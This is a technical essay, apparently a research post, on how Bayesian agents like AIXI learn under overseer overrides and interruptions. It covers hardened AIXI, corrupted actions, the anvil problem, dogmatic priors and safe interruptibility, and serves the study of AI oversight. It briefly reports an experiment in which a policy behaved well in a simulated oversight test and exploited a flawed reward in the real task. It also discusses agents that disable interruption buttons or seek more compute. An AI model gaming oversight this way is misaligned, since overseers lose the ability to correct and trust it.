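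Convergence is slow and noisy. G leads whenever more than 58% of attempts have succeeded. The chance of this is still about one in four after 50 attempts, and falls to about one in 200 after 1,000.

If the overseer overrides fewer than about 53% of attempts, the evidence favours G. At an override rate of 50%, for example, 60% of attempts succeed and the robot becomes certain that the bridge is good. It is right about the bridge, but it expects 90% of its attempts to succeed.

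More data can't fix this, because the class contains no environment with a success rate of 0.54. In the bound above, D's misfit grows by 0.282 nats with every attempt, so the bound soon becomes too loose to be useful. Veness and colleagues point out that if the mixture fails to predict the environment well, the class contains no good model of it. A designer could therefore use poor predictions as a warning sign. A robot that is certain of D expects a success rate of 0.2 on the bridge, but its history shows 0.54. The posterior does not reflect this discrepancy, because Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with each other. The robot may also stop trying the bridge, and so stop collecting this evidence, because the road looks better under D.

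### A robot that considers overrides

The error disappears if the designer tells the robot the override rule. The two hypotheses then become G with the overseer, which predicts 0.54, and D with the overseer, which predicts 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.26. The evidence favours G by about 0.18 nats per attempt. A record of executed actions would supply 0.46, because it shows which outcomes came from the bridge. Over 50 attempts, the robot gains about 9 nats of evidence for G instead of 23.

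Usually the robot has to learn the rule as well. Suppose its hypotheses combine every bridge quality with every override rate. Then a mediocre bridge that succeeds 54% of the time with no overseer leads to the same predictions as a good bridge with the overseer. So does a bridge that succeeds 70% of the time with an overseer who intervenes on 40% of attempts. These hypotheses assign the same probability to every history, so the ratio of their weights never changes. The robot's predictions for supervised mornings become accurate, but its belief about the bridge will always depend on its prior.

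The ambiguity matters if the overseer leaves. Suppose a ferry with a success rate of 0.7 opens the same day. The robot should take the bridge if the bridge is good and the ferry if the bridge is mediocre, but it cannot tell from its history which kind of bridge it is.

For AIXI, the two descriptions of the bridge define the same environment, so they are a single hypothesis with a single weight. That hypothesis doesn't include the designer's distinction between the world and the overseer. If the designer instead gives each program its own weight, the program for the mediocre bridge has an advantage because it doesn't need to describe an overseer.

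Percepts that show what the robot did can separate the hypotheses. Suppose the robot can read its mileage each evening, and the road is longer than the bridge. If the bridge is mediocre and there is no overseer, every attempt ends with the bridge's mileage, so a single road reading rules out that hypothesis. Even if the odometer gives the wrong route 5% of the time, the readings alone supply about 1.1 nats of evidence per attempt in favour of an override. The robot can then learn the override rate from the share of road readings and the quality of the bridge from the success rate on the other mornings. A label in the history could serve the same purpose. In both cases, the problem from the ice example returns if the overseer decides which mornings are safe for crossing.

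### Two versions of AIXI

Wyeth's earlier post addresses what AIXI should do when its history contains actions it would not have chosen. The usual definition specifies AIXI's behaviour only on histories that AIXI itself can produce. There are at least two ways to extend it to other histories, and they correspond to the two unmarked records.

Plain AIXI conditions on the actions that actually took place and plans optimally from there. The earlier post compares it to someone who watches a clumsy friend play a video game, sees every button press, and then takes the controller. The watcher learns from the friend's mistakes how the game responds to those buttons, but has no reason to expect more mistakes after taking over.

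The alternative, which Wyeth credits to himself and Hutter and now calls hardened AIXI, disregards the executed actions. It works out what AIXI would have chosen at the first step, combines this with the first percept to work out the second choice, and continues up to the present:

a*₁ = π(empty history), a*₂ = π(a*₁e₁), a*₃ = π(a*₁e₁a*₂e₂), …

Here π is AIXI's policy, made deterministic by a fixed rule for breaking ties. The agent chooses its next action as if the reconstructed history a*₁e₁a*₂e₂ … were the real one. This is equivalent to recording intended actions, except that the agent recomputes them at each step and has to remember only its percepts. The calculation at step t takes about t times as long.

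Plain AIXI and hardened AIXI respond differently to a fault. In an example that Wyeth attributes to Samuel Alexander, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. Plain AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to "just behave properly". Hardened AIXI compares what happened with what it would have chosen, so it can learn that its choices have less effect in those rooms. If a fault always swaps two actions, it can learn that selecting either one has the effect of the other, and choose accordingly.

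### The theorem on action corruption

The earlier post proves that hardened AIXI, acting in μ with its actions corrupted by f, receives percepts with the same probabilities as an uncorrupted AIXI acting in μ_f:

P(e₁ … eₜ | hardened AIXI in μ, corrupted by f) = P(e₁ … eₜ | AIXI in μ_f, uncorrupted)

The proof starts with the probability of a sequence of executed actions and percepts in μ, which is a product over steps. Each step's factor is the probability that the wrapper executes a′ᵢ, averaged over the actions the agent might have intended, times the probability that μ then produces eᵢ. Hardened AIXI is deterministic and its actions depend only on percepts, so at each step it can intend only one action, a*ᵢ, and the average reduces to f(a′ᵢ | a*ᵢ, …). Summing over all executed sequences then gives the definition of μ_f with a*₁ … a*ₜ as the intended actions. The same argument works for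 any deterministic policy.

Because the percepts include the rewards, the two agents also have the same expected reward. The post concludes that hardened AIXI deals optimally with any computable corruption. This is optimal only in the sense that, by the theorem, the agent does no worse under corruption than AIXI would in μ_f. AIXI may itself do badly there if its prior is unfavourable. An override can also make high reward impossible, whatever the agent learns.

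The post adds a corollary for an agent whose percepts show the actions it executed. To such an agent, μ_f looks like a world that sometimes visibly changes the agent's actions. The bridge robot is partly in this position, because its mileage reading gives it partial information about the actions it executed.

### Learning to avoid damage

Wyeth developed hardened AIXI in response to a well-known objection called the anvil problem. AIXI cannot represent the possibility that it runs on a computer inside its environment, so it might drop an anvil on that computer to see what happens. In the earlier post's remedy, engineers first teach the agent about the physical world, then tamper with its hardware in small, reversible ways. The executed actions then differ from the recomputed ones in a pattern that follows from physics. An agent that already models the physics needs few extra bits to describe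 this pattern, so environments of the form μ_f gain weight. These environments predict that crushing the computer would cause permanent interference, perhaps with zero reward from then on, so the agent avoids dropping the anvil. Plain AIXI can't draw this conclusion because it treats the altered actions as given and learns nothing about their cause.

The earlier post argues that hardened AIXI would not go further and conclude that physics determines everything it does, so that its choices make no difference. When nobody is tampering with the hardware, the agent computes its own choices exactly, while a physical model of the computer would predict them only roughly. So the hypothesis that its choices have effects predicts better whenever the agent is working normally.

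In the comments, readers objected to Hutter's argument that AIXI would be safe from anvils because people who believed in an immaterial soul mostly got along fine. They said that pain protects people, and that people who don't feel it injure themselves, sometimes fatally. Wyeth answered that engineers can lower the reward when the machine is at risk, and accepted that other safeguards would probably be necessary. When another reader doubted that anyone could explain to AIXI what its body is, he replied that sensors could send a penalty signal without that explanation. He was less sure whether AIXI would expect the destruction of its body to end its percepts. AIXI treats an end of percepts as zero reward forever, which deters it only if zero is a low reward.

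Another objection was that real agents only approximate AIXI. A commenter argued that an approximation could foresee the effects of losing computing power but not those of a large upgrade, and Wyeth called this an open question. The post also raises the worry that an approximation with more computing power than before might recompute its past choices, find that it would now choose better, and interpret the difference as corruption. It might then seek more computing power to prevent this. In his 2025 post, Wyeth writes that he no longer expects the theory of AIXI to address limits on computation directly.

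The argument about anvils is informal, and it also applies to overseers. A stop button that reduces reward is the same kind of fact about μ_f as a radioactive room that reduces reward. Langlois and Everitt encountered this problem in two gridworld tasks. One has a button that disables interruptions, and in the other the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which its actions are likely to be random. Q-learning, which learned from executed actions, left the button alone but drank the whisky. Langlois and Everitt say that it would learn to avoid the whisky if it observed the actions it chose, before they were modified. A designer who wants both results therefore has to decide, for each source of interference, which action the agent should see.

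### Overseers outside the hypothesis class

Some overseers do not define an environment. Suppose the overseer runs a copy of the robot's program each morning in a simulation with a pedestrian on the bridge. If the simulated robot fails to brake, the overseer sends the real one by road. Two robots that have identical histories and both intend to take the bridge can then have success rates of 0.9 and 0.3, and no function of the history and the intended action can give both numbers. Langlois and Everitt state that, in general, a modification can count as part of the world's dynamics only if it depends on what the policy does in the current state, and not on the policy as a whole.

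A robot whose program never changes may still predict its own mornings well. If it fails the simulation every time, it learns that its attempts succeed at a rate of 0.3, which is true for that robot. But it can't represent that braking in the simulation would open the bridge to it. In Langlois and Everitt's simulated-oversight experiment, an evolutionary algorithm that scored whole policies by their total reward did exploit such a connection, finding a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flawed reward in the real task.

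AIXI is also harder to compute than any environment in its class, as Wyeth and Hutter note. An overseer whose decisions depend on AIXI's exact policy may therefore be impossible to compute with any program AIXI considers. A second AIXI as overseer would raise the same problem. Wyeth and Hutter recommend using reflective oracles, which answer questions about the output of programs that may themselves consult the oracle. With such an oracle, a version of AIXI is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so the class can contain both the agent and an equally capable overseer. Reflective oracles do not help with the simulated pedestrian, because an environment takes only a history and an action as input.

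Even when the true environment is outside the class, by the theorem of Veness and colleagues, the mixture's average error still goes to zero if some environment in the class has a total misfit that grows more slowly than the number of steps. An overseer whose unusual decisions become rarer over time could meet this condition, but one who departs from every computable rule at a steady rate would not.

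### A person or a signal

An agent that predicts every override may still not have learned that a person is deciding. Suppose a warning light comes on when the bridge needs inspection, and the operator sends the robot by road whenever she sees it. The robot can also observe the light, so it could explain its history by a rule about the light or by a model of an operator who watches it. As long as the operator always responds, both explanations predict the same percepts, and the shorter program has the greater weight.

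The rule about the light and the model of the operator differ on mornings when the light is on and the operator is away, provided the robot can tell that she is away. The rule then predicts a success rate of 0.3, and the model predicts 0.9. If the model is correct, each such morning adds about 0.79 nats of evidence for it. Suppose the model takes 20 more bits to describe than the rule, a disadvantage of 13.9 nats. The robot then needs about 18 such mornings to overcome it. If the operator never takes a day off, the robot will go on predicting from the light.

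An agent with a stop button might receive a 1 when the button is down and a 0 otherwise. A rock falling on the button produces the same 1 as an operator's hand. A designer may accept this because an accidental stop usually does little harm, whereas a system for telling hands from rocks could fail in an emergency. An agent trained with such a button learns what follows a 1, but it learns what causes a 1 only to the extent that its other percepts help predict it.

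## What if the agent also predicts its own actions?

An ordinary Bayes mixture takes the agent's actions as given and predicts only percepts. Some researchers have studied agents that predict both, because a real agent is a physical part of the world and the same laws govern its percepts and its actions. If the history lists executed actions without marking which ones were overrides, such an agent predicts an override as it would any other action. But it may then draw conclusions about the world from the overseer's choices even when those choices carry no information about it.

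### How actions become evidence

A joint hypothesis λ assigns a probability to each action as well as to each percept. Bayes' rule then gives:

w(λ | a₁e₁ … aₜeₜ) ∝ w(λ) · λ(a₁) · λ(e₁ | a₁) · … · λ(aₜ | a₁e₁ … eₜ₋₁) · λ(eₜ | a₁e₁ … aₜ)

In an ordinary mixture, the action factors cancel because they are the same for every environment, but here each hypothesis assigns its own probabilities to actions. A hypothesis can therefore gain weight by predicting the overseer's actions well, which also gives its percept predictions more weight.

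Suppose a designer expects robots to use good bridges often and damaged ones less often, and gives the robot two joint hypotheses with equal weight. Under the first, the bridge is good and the robot crosses it on 90% of mornings. Under the second, the bridge is damaged and the robot crosses it on 40% of mornings. In fact the bridge is good, the robot always intends to cross it, and the overseer sends it by road on a random 60% of mornings. The crossings favour the good bridge by an average of 0.46 nats per morning. But the executed actions favour the second hypothesis by

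0.4 · ln(0.4 / 0.9) + 0.6 · ln(0.6 / 0.1) ≈ 0.75

nats per morning. On balance the robot moves towards the damaged bridge by 0.29 nats per morning, and after 50 mornings the typical odds are about two million to one. By then it has crossed about 20 times and succeeded about 18 times, and its record of these crossings is accurate.

A wider class corrects the error. Suppose the designer adds the two missing combinations, a good bridge crossed on 40% of mornings and a damaged one crossed on 90%, with a prior weight of 0.01 each, and lowers the original two to 0.49 each. The true description, the good bridge crossed on 40% of mornings, starts ln 49 ≈ 3.9 nats behind the damaged bridge crossed on 40% of mornings. Both predict the overseer equally well, so only the outcomes of the crossings distinguish them, and these close the gap in about nine mornings.

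### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter analyse a joint agent with a far wider class of hypotheses. Their joint AIXI predicts the alternating sequence of actions and percepts with Solomonoff's universal mixture, which gives simpler hypotheses more weight. It plans using the probability this mixture assigns to each percept, given the history and the next action. Like ordinary AIXI, this agent is harder to compute than any hypothesis in its class. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume nothing about where the actions come from and consider the worst possible action sequence, which could also come from an overseer.

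In Wyeth and Hutter's test environment, the action is 0 or 1 and the percept is a reward equal to the action. The ordinary mixture learns to predict this reward for every action sequence. The test environment gives each correct percept probability 1, so the mixture's probability for the whole run of correct percepts never falls below that environment's prior weight. They prove that under the joint mixture, this probability tends to zero for some action sequence.

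Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) constructed the sequence behind this result in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. They fix a small threshold and compute increasingly accurate lower estimates of the mixture's probabilities. Whenever the estimate for one continuation of the string exceeds the threshold, they append the opposite bit. Each step excludes at least that much probability, so the string stops growing after finitely many steps. Both continuations then have very low probability, but the string is much more probable because a short program containing the threshold can generate it. The mixture is therefore almost certain that the sequence will end there. Joining infinitely many such strings, each chosen to keep this effect after the earlier ones, gives a sequence on which the mixture repeatedly makes this mistake. In the test environment, the actions follow this sequence and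 the percepts copy it.

A mixture can expect a sequence to end because some of its programs halt or run forever without further output. On this sequence, the probability of the correct percept falls below some fixed number less than 1 infinitely often, so the product of these probabilities tends to zero. The missing probability goes to the sequence ending, not to the wrong percept. Lattimore and colleagues note that the correct percept's probability always stays above a positive constant. An agent that picked the likelier of the two percepts would eventually be right every time.

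### What the result says about overseers

No program can print the harmful sequence, because no program can determine when a string has received its last bit, since a later estimate might still cross the threshold. If a program could print the actions, a slightly longer one could print them together with their copies. That longer program would be one of the mixture's hypotheses, so the mixture would learn to predict the percepts.

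Random overrides also produce uncomputable sequences, since almost no sequence of coin tosses is computable, but these sequences come from a computable distribution. For such distributions, Solomonoff's theorem guarantees convergence with probability 1. So if the robot's policy, the override rule and the bridge are all computable, the joint mixture learns to predict supervised mornings. The negative result shows that the joint mixture lacks the guarantee that the ordinary mixture has for every action sequence, so a designer who uses the joint mixture has to assume something about the source of the actions. The result gives no reason to think that a timer, a safety filter or an ordinary operator would mislead the joint mixture.

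If an overseer chose every action by a computable rule, the history would be easier to learn than if joint AIXI chose the actions itself. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce a harmful sequence if nobody interfered.

### The repaired version and the open case

The usual fix is Solomonoff normalisation, which divides the probability of each possible next symbol by the total for all of them, so that no probability is left for the sequence ending. With this change, the joint model learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class. For any infinite sequence of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct next percept tends to 1, provided the environment keeps producing percepts.

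The proof cuts off each program that predicts a wrong percept at the point of its first mistake, which is possible because a deterministic environment's correct percept is computable from the history. The shortened program prints one finite string and stops. Along any infinite sequence, the share of the mixture's weight on such programs goes to zero, so the probability of a wrong percept does too.

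The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it does not cover stochastic environments such as the bridge, where even a good crossing fails one time in ten. Lattimore and colleagues list the stochastic case as an open question and expect it to need a different approach. Wyeth and Hutter think the positive result is unlikely to extend to it. The question matters only for actions that no computable process generates, since Solomonoff's theorem already covers the others.

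Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that keeps the joint hypotheses but uses only their percept predictions and updates their weights only on percepts. This mixture gives any sequence of percepts at least as much probability, up to a constant factor, as joint AIXI's mixture or the ordinary mixture does, so it learns the copying environment whatever the actions are, even without normalisation.

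### Independent and correlated priors

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, also predicts its own actions but keeps two separate mixtures. One covers environments and learns only from percepts, and the other covers policies and learns only from actions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes the agent as replacing planning entirely with an interaction between the two models. Keeping the mixtures separate amounts to using a product prior, w(π, ν) = w(π) · w(ν), which treats the policy and the environment as independent. Under this prior, random overrides lead the robot to expect to take the road on about 60% of mornings, but its beliefs about the bridge depend only on the crossings.

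Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents with a single mixture over "universes", each of which describes both the agent's behaviour and its environment. They measure how strongly a prior links the two by

S = ln( w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) )

Under a product prior, S is zero everywhere, and the agent provably behaves exactly like one with two separate mixtures. In the example with four hypotheses, the true combination has S = ln(0.01 / 0.25) ≈ −3.2, so the bound on the robot's total prediction error on actions and percepts is 4.6 nats, compared with 1.4 under the product prior.

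A correlated prior helps when the overseer's choices depend on the state of the world. The inspector described earlier overrides 60% of attempts if the bridge is good and 90% if it is damaged. If the robot's prior contains only these two combinations, the inspector's decisions provide 0.31 nats per morning in favour of a good bridge, on top of the 0.46 from crossings. With a product prior over the same policies and bridge qualities, the robot gets only the 0.46, because each policy has the same probability under both bridge qualities.

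Meulemans and colleagues prove that a correlated mixture predicts at least as well as its product counterpart on average over universes drawn from the correlated prior. This result is useful to a designer only if the prior reflects how overseers behave. It does not help the robot if its prior gives high probability to frequent crossings of good bridges but its overseer intervenes at random.

The correlated robot also treats its own choices as if the inspector had made them. If the inspector retires and the robot decides to cross, that decision alone multiplies its odds that the bridge is good by 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. Action-conditional mixtures avoid this error because they don't treat the agent's own actions as evidence about the world. A joint agent can avoid it when planning by treating its next action as an intervention, which leaves its beliefs about the universe unchanged. Meulemans and colleagues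 choose not to do this, partly because they want agents to infer from their own choices what similar agents will do, and partly because current foundation models also predict from ordinary conditional probabilities.

Neither prior solves the ice problem by itself. A joint hypothesis can include the ice and the overseer's response to it. But the same probabilities for every history also follow from a hypothesis with no ice, in which the robot crosses on a random half of mornings and succeeds at the recorded rates. The robot therefore can't use the record to decide which hypothesis to trust once the overseer leaves. Even if its model includes the ice, the robot must treat past executed actions as evidence about past ice, but must not treat its own next action as evidence about the ice that morning.

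### Agents that can model themselves

These agents can reliably learn to predict their histories only if their class contains a good description of what produces the actions, including the agent and the overseer. Kim and Lee write that the original proof of Self-AIXI's long-run optimality relies on unjustified assumptions, and they propose a version that sometimes explores at random. Wyeth objects that the original paper requires the agent's own policy to be in its class but gives no example of such a class. Reflective oracles provide one, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* uses them to construct versions of Self-AIXI.

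Wyeth's own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, combines a joint mixture with a reflective oracle and plans one step ahead. If the environment, the policy and the override rule are all computable with the oracle, the process that produces the executed actions is in the agent's class, so its predictions become accurate along the history it experiences. Wyeth also argues that the agent's estimates of action values converge to the correct values despite continued overrides, provided that the override rule always leaves every action a fixed minimum chance of execution. The bridge overseer does not meet this condition, because it never turns an intended road trip into a crossing.

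Unlike hardened AIXI, self-reflective AIXI can't correct for an overseer who always swaps two actions. It selects its intended action, and the overseer substitutes the other one.

With reflective oracles, the choice between a joint prior and a product prior matters much less, because Wyeth shows that the two mixtures assign the same probabilities up to a constant factor. The class of environments includes one whose prediction for the bridge depends on the inspector's past decisions in the history, so a robot with a product prior can also learn from the inspector, although it may take longer. Nobody has proved this equivalence for ordinary AIXI's class, and the copying environment rules out a closely related equivalence.

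The convergence theorem of Meulemans and colleagues applies to any policy. If the mixture gives the true universe positive weight, its predictions of both actions and percepts converge with probability 1. An overridden agent's executed actions follow their own policy, so the theorem covers them without modification. But the class must contain the universe with the overseer in it, not just one with the agent and the bridge. Meulemans and colleagues build suitable classes with reflective oracles and with an alternative they call the reflective universal inductor. They also require the mixture to give every finite history positive probability, so the agent's beliefs stay well defined even after an override it thought almost impossible.

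The simplicity prior favours universes in which agents resemble one another, because two similar programs have a shorter joint description than two unrelated ones. This could help an agent whose overseer is another copy of the same system, since what the agent learns about its own behaviour would also help it predict the overrides. The prior could slow learning if the overseer works quite differently.

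All these agents can assign a probability to an overridden action, but an unmarked history does not show who chose it. The robot might pick its route at random, or it might always intend to take the bridge while an overseer intervenes at random. Universes of these two kinds can give every history the same probability, in which case the robot can learn from its history how often it will go by road, but not whether the overseer or its own policy is responsible.

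## What can the agent not learn where the overseer always steps in?

Suppose the overseer stops every attempt to cross the bridge, so that f(road | bridge) = 1. The wrapper records the executed actions accurately, so the history contains road trips but no crossings. Road trips do not distinguish G from D, so the odds stay at 1:1 however many mornings pass. The robot's estimate of the probability that a crossing would succeed stays at its initial value of 0.55.

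Changing the record does not help. If the history lists intended actions and the robot knows the override rule, an attempt at the bridge succeeds with probability 0.3 under both hypotheses, so the odds stay even. A label would show that the robot went by road against its intention, but not how the crossing would have gone.

The prior therefore determines what the robot does if the overseer leaves. A robot that looks one morning ahead will cross the bridge if it gives G a weight above 1/7, because its expected success rate there, 0.2 + 0.7 · w(G), then exceeds the road's 0.3. Two robots that start with weights of 0.1 and 0.2 for G will choose different routes, however many supervised mornings they have had. Their disagreement has no effect while the overseer stays, because both go by road anyway.

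### Accurate predictions and untried actions

The convergence guarantee described earlier covers only the sequence that actually occurs. Take an environment ν that agrees with the true environment μ about everything except what happens once the robot crosses the bridge. For every history h without a crossing, the two give the recorded percepts the same probability, and Bayes' rule leaves their relative weight where it began:

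w(ν | h) / w(μ | h) = w(ν) / w(μ)

The mixture's predictions can therefore become perfect while a fixed share of its weight stays on ν. A large class contains many environments like ν. In one, every crossing succeeds, in another, every crossing fails, and in a third, the first crossing also blocks the road.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, describes the same limit in terms of expected reward. While AIXI follows a policy, its estimate of what that policy will earn converges to the truth, but its estimates for actions it does not take can stay wrong. If the overseer always steps in, the robot learns how much it earns when it always ends up on the road, but not what it would earn if it could cross the bridge.

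### A false belief that keeps its weight

Leike and Hutter construct a prior under which a belief of this kind controls everything AIXI does. They choose any computable policy π and define an environment ν that behaves exactly as AIXI's ordinary mixture ξ predicts, provided the agent follows π. If the agent ever does anything else, ν gives it a reward of 0 for ever, which they call hell. The new mixture combines the two, with ε a small positive number:

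ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability, so the posterior weight of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε), which is about 0.99 for ε = 0.01. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected value of any deviation is below ε, so AIXI follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε. A single deviation followed by a positive reward would refute ν, but AIXI never deviates. Leike and Hutter call this kind of prior dogmatic.

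An overseer who always steps in can preserve a false belief even if the agent is willing to test it. Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses, G and a false one with weight p, under which the first crossing destroys the robot and it earns nothing afterwards. A patient robot expects an average of 0.9 · (1 − p) per morning from the bridge and 0.3 from the road, so it stays off the bridge only if p is above 2/3. At p = 0.5 it would cross on the first morning, and one success would reduce the weight of the false hypothesis to zero. If the overseer blocks every attempt, the weight is still 0.5 after ten years.

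An important exception is an agent in an ergodic Markov decision process whose planning horizon grows without limit. In such an environment, the agent can recover from any mistake because it can always get back to where it was. Leike and Hutter note that the Bayes-optimal policy then approaches the best possible value after any history, including one shaped by an overseer. Once the overseer leaves, a robot that plans for the next thousand mornings can give up a few of them to test the bridge. The exception does not cover the usual geometric discounting, which reduces the value of a reward by a fixed factor for each step of delay, because the horizon then never grows.

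### When a preference for simple hypotheses fills the gap

AIXI's prior gives more weight to shorter programs, which sometimes leads to correct beliefs about untried actions. Suppose a town has 20 bridges. The robot has crossed 19 of them many times and found them good, but the overseer always blocks the north bridge. A program in which all 20 are good is shorter than one that makes an exception for the north bridge. If the exception takes ten extra bits, the prior gives the uniform rule 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) times as much weight, and the history never changes this ratio.

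The robot's confidence is justified if the overseer has an unrelated reason for the block, such as a contract that keeps robots off private land. But overseers usually block an action because they expect it to do harm. If the north bridge is closed because it is cracked, the exception is real, but the robot puts the odds against it at about 1,000 to 1. A preference for simplicity is least reliable for the actions that a competent overseer is most likely to block. The robot could do better with hypotheses that link overrides to damage, as with the inspector, because a block would then be evidence of damage.

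Simplicity also depends on the programming language in which the designer measures program length. The choice matters little for pure prediction, because it changes the error bound only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee, because the dogmatic prior is itself a simplicity prior for a suitably chosen language. For ε = 0.01, translating a program from the ordinary language into that one adds at most seven bits.

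A designer might require short translations in both directions. Translating from the dogmatic language back into the ordinary one takes a description of π and ε, so this requirement would rule out elaborate dogmas but not simple ones such as "always take the road". Leike and Hutter add that the requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the reference language. They report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify natural languages by how easily each can simulate the others, and found that the probability distribution he sought does not exist.

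### Letting some attempts through

Orseau and Armstrong let the agent act without interruption some of the time, so that it can learn from experience what happens then. In their interruption operator, the bound θₜ on the probability of interruption has to rise towards 1 so that interruptions become reliable, but slowly enough for the agent to keep learning.

If the overseer calls for an interruption every morning, the robot's attempt to cross on morning t succeeds with probability 1 − θₜ, and the expected number of crossings is the sum of these probabilities. If the sum is finite, the crossings eventually stop, but if it is infinite and the draws are independent, the robot crosses infinitely many times with probability 1. The table compares three schedules for a robot that always intends to take the bridge.

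| θₜ | Chance of getting through at step 1,000,000 | Expected crossings in the first million steps | Expected crossings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 400,000 | infinite |
| 1 − 1/log(t+1), from t = 2 | 7% | about 78,600 | infinite |
| 1 − 1/t² | one in a trillion | 1.64 | 1.64 |

Under the third schedule, the robot is certain to cross on the first morning, because θ₁ = 0. The chance that it never crosses again is exactly one half. Even if the bridge is good, a first crossing fails one time in ten, so about 5% of robots would be permanently left with odds of 8:1 against a good bridge. Under the logarithmic schedule, the robot crosses about 18 times in its first 50 mornings, which typically provides about 21 nats of evidence for G, and it keeps crossing after that.

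The drawback is that the override often fails. With the logarithmic schedule, about 7% of interruptions still have no effect at step one million. The failure rate falls to 5% after about 485 million steps and to 1% only after about 10⁴³ steps.

Simpler worlds allow a faster schedule. For a finite Markov decision process in which every state can be reached from every other, Orseau and Armstrong prove that the failure rate can fall as 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the current state. After a million visits it is 0.1%. The agent's rate of random exploration also falls as 1/√n. The agent can try an action it doesn't favour only if it explores at a moment when the interruption fails, so the probability of a trial is proportional to 1/n. The sum of 1/n is infinite, but it would be finite if both rates fell as a higher power of 1/n, so they cannot both fall that fast.

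The problem is harder when several agents work together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives each agent its own interruption scheme, independent of the others. If three robots use the logarithmic schedule and overseers call for all three to stop, the chance at step one million that all three still act as they intended is about one in 2,600. The robots therefore have much more difficulty learning what they can achieve only by acting together than what each can do alone.

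### Orseau and Armstrong's universal agent

A single crossing is a useful test in the bridge example, but in a general environment the agent may need a long sequence of correct actions to discover that its model is wrong. Orseau and Armstrong show that a modified version of an existing agent can still learn under interruptions in this setting. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) designed the original agent, in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, to learn in every deterministic computable environment.

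The agent works from a fixed list of all such environments, μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on. It follows the optimal policy for the first environment on the list that is consistent with its history, rather than averaging over them all. An environment is consistent if it would have produced every recorded percept, so a single mismatch eliminates it permanently. Lattimore and Hutter expect the agent to behave much like AIXI if the list is ordered from simple to complex, except that it never stops exploring.

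Exploration comes in bursts of random actions. In the original design, a burst starts at step t with probability 1/t and lasts log t steps. Orseau and Armstrong make two changes:

- They raise the probability of starting a burst to √(t+1) − √t, which is roughly 1/(2√t). In the first million steps, this gives about 1,000 bursts instead of about 14. The original rate would have required θₜ = 1 − 1/log(log t), under which 38% of interruptions would still fail at step one million.
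- They let the agent change its model only after an exploration phase. This simplifies the proof, and they expect the theorem to hold without it.

Even with the extra bursts, the agent explores on only about 1% of its first million steps.

### Why exploration has to run uninterrupted

The first step of the proof is to show that the agent changes its model only finitely many times. The true environment is on the agent's list of models, and no percept can eliminate it. If it is number 40, the agent can discard at most 39 models before reaching it. The model it settles on may be the true environment or a false one that its history never contradicts.

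Suppose the final model is false and its policy keeps earning noticeably less reward than the best policy would. Then the model must overestimate the reward from its own policy, underestimate the reward from the best policy, or both. Following a policy whose reward the model misestimates in this way will produce a percept that the model did not predict. This takes at most a fixed number of steps τ, because geometric discounting makes later rewards too small to account for the difference. The bursts of exploration grow longer over time, so they eventually exceed τ.

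A burst carries out the right test only by chance. With |A| available actions, the probability that one starts at step k, escapes interruption for τ steps and happens to choose the right action each time is roughly

(1/√k) · (1/log k)^τ · (1/|A|)^τ

The middle factor accounts for interruptions. An override partway through replaces an action in the sequence, and the test may then reveal nothing. But for any fixed τ, the middle factor eventually exceeds 1/k^(1/4), so the whole expression eventually exceeds a constant times 1/k^(3/4). Its sum over all the steps where the model's policy falls short is infinite. With probability 1, some burst therefore completes the test and eliminates the model, which contradicts the assumption that it was final.

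This step appears to allow a faster schedule. It also holds if θₜ = 1 − 1/(log t)², under which only about 0.5% of interruptions fail at step one million. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the probability of interruption can grow faster while preserving some guarantee of convergence.

The argument does not establish how long learning takes. At step one million, a burst lasts about 14 steps, and on average one of its actions goes uninterrupted, which is enough to test a single crossing. But suppose a test needs five particular actions in a row, the agent has two actions to choose from, and the overseer calls for an interruption at every step. The expected number of completed tests then reaches one only after about 10¹⁹ steps, or about 500 million years at a thousand steps per second.

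### Weak asymptotic optimality

Orseau and Armstrong conclude that their agent is safely interruptible in the sense of weak asymptotic optimality:

(1/t) · Σ [ V*(hₖ) − V^π(hₖ) ] → 0, summed over k = 1, …, t

hₖ is the actual history up to step k, including interruptions. V*(hₖ) is the highest discounted reward any policy could expect from that point on, and V^π(hₖ) is what the base policy would earn if there were no more interruptions. The theorem holds with probability 1 for θₜ = 1 − 1/log(t+1), for every initiation function and interruption policy. The agent may still make serious mistakes infinitely often, but the fraction of steps with such mistakes goes to zero.

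A strong version of the property would require the difference to go to zero, not just its average. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent can achieve this in all deterministic computable environments if the discount function is computable. Their proof uses a world in which the action "up" always earns 0.5 and "down" earns nothing, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". In a second world, identical up to that point, a long enough run of "down" would unlock a reward of 1 at every later step, but the agent never finds this out. Its history lacks the same evidence as it would if an overseer blocked every long run of "down".

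Weak optimality is seriously flawed as a safety guarantee because it compares the agent only with the best policy from its current situation. If the agent enters a state it can never leave, in which every policy earns nothing, it counts as optimal because no policy does better there. Lattimore and Hutter point this out, and Leike and Hutter add that to satisfy the criterion, an agent has to take actions it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. If a crossing really would destroy the robot, the logarithmic schedule would eventually let it cross, and the theorem would still hold.

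### Why AIXI does not qualify

Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility must hold for every initiation function, including one that never calls for an interruption. A safely interruptible agent must therefore be weakly asymptotically optimal when it is never interrupted. Laurent Orseau had already proved that AIXI lacks this property because it stops exploring too early in some environments, so AIXI fails the definition even without interruptions.

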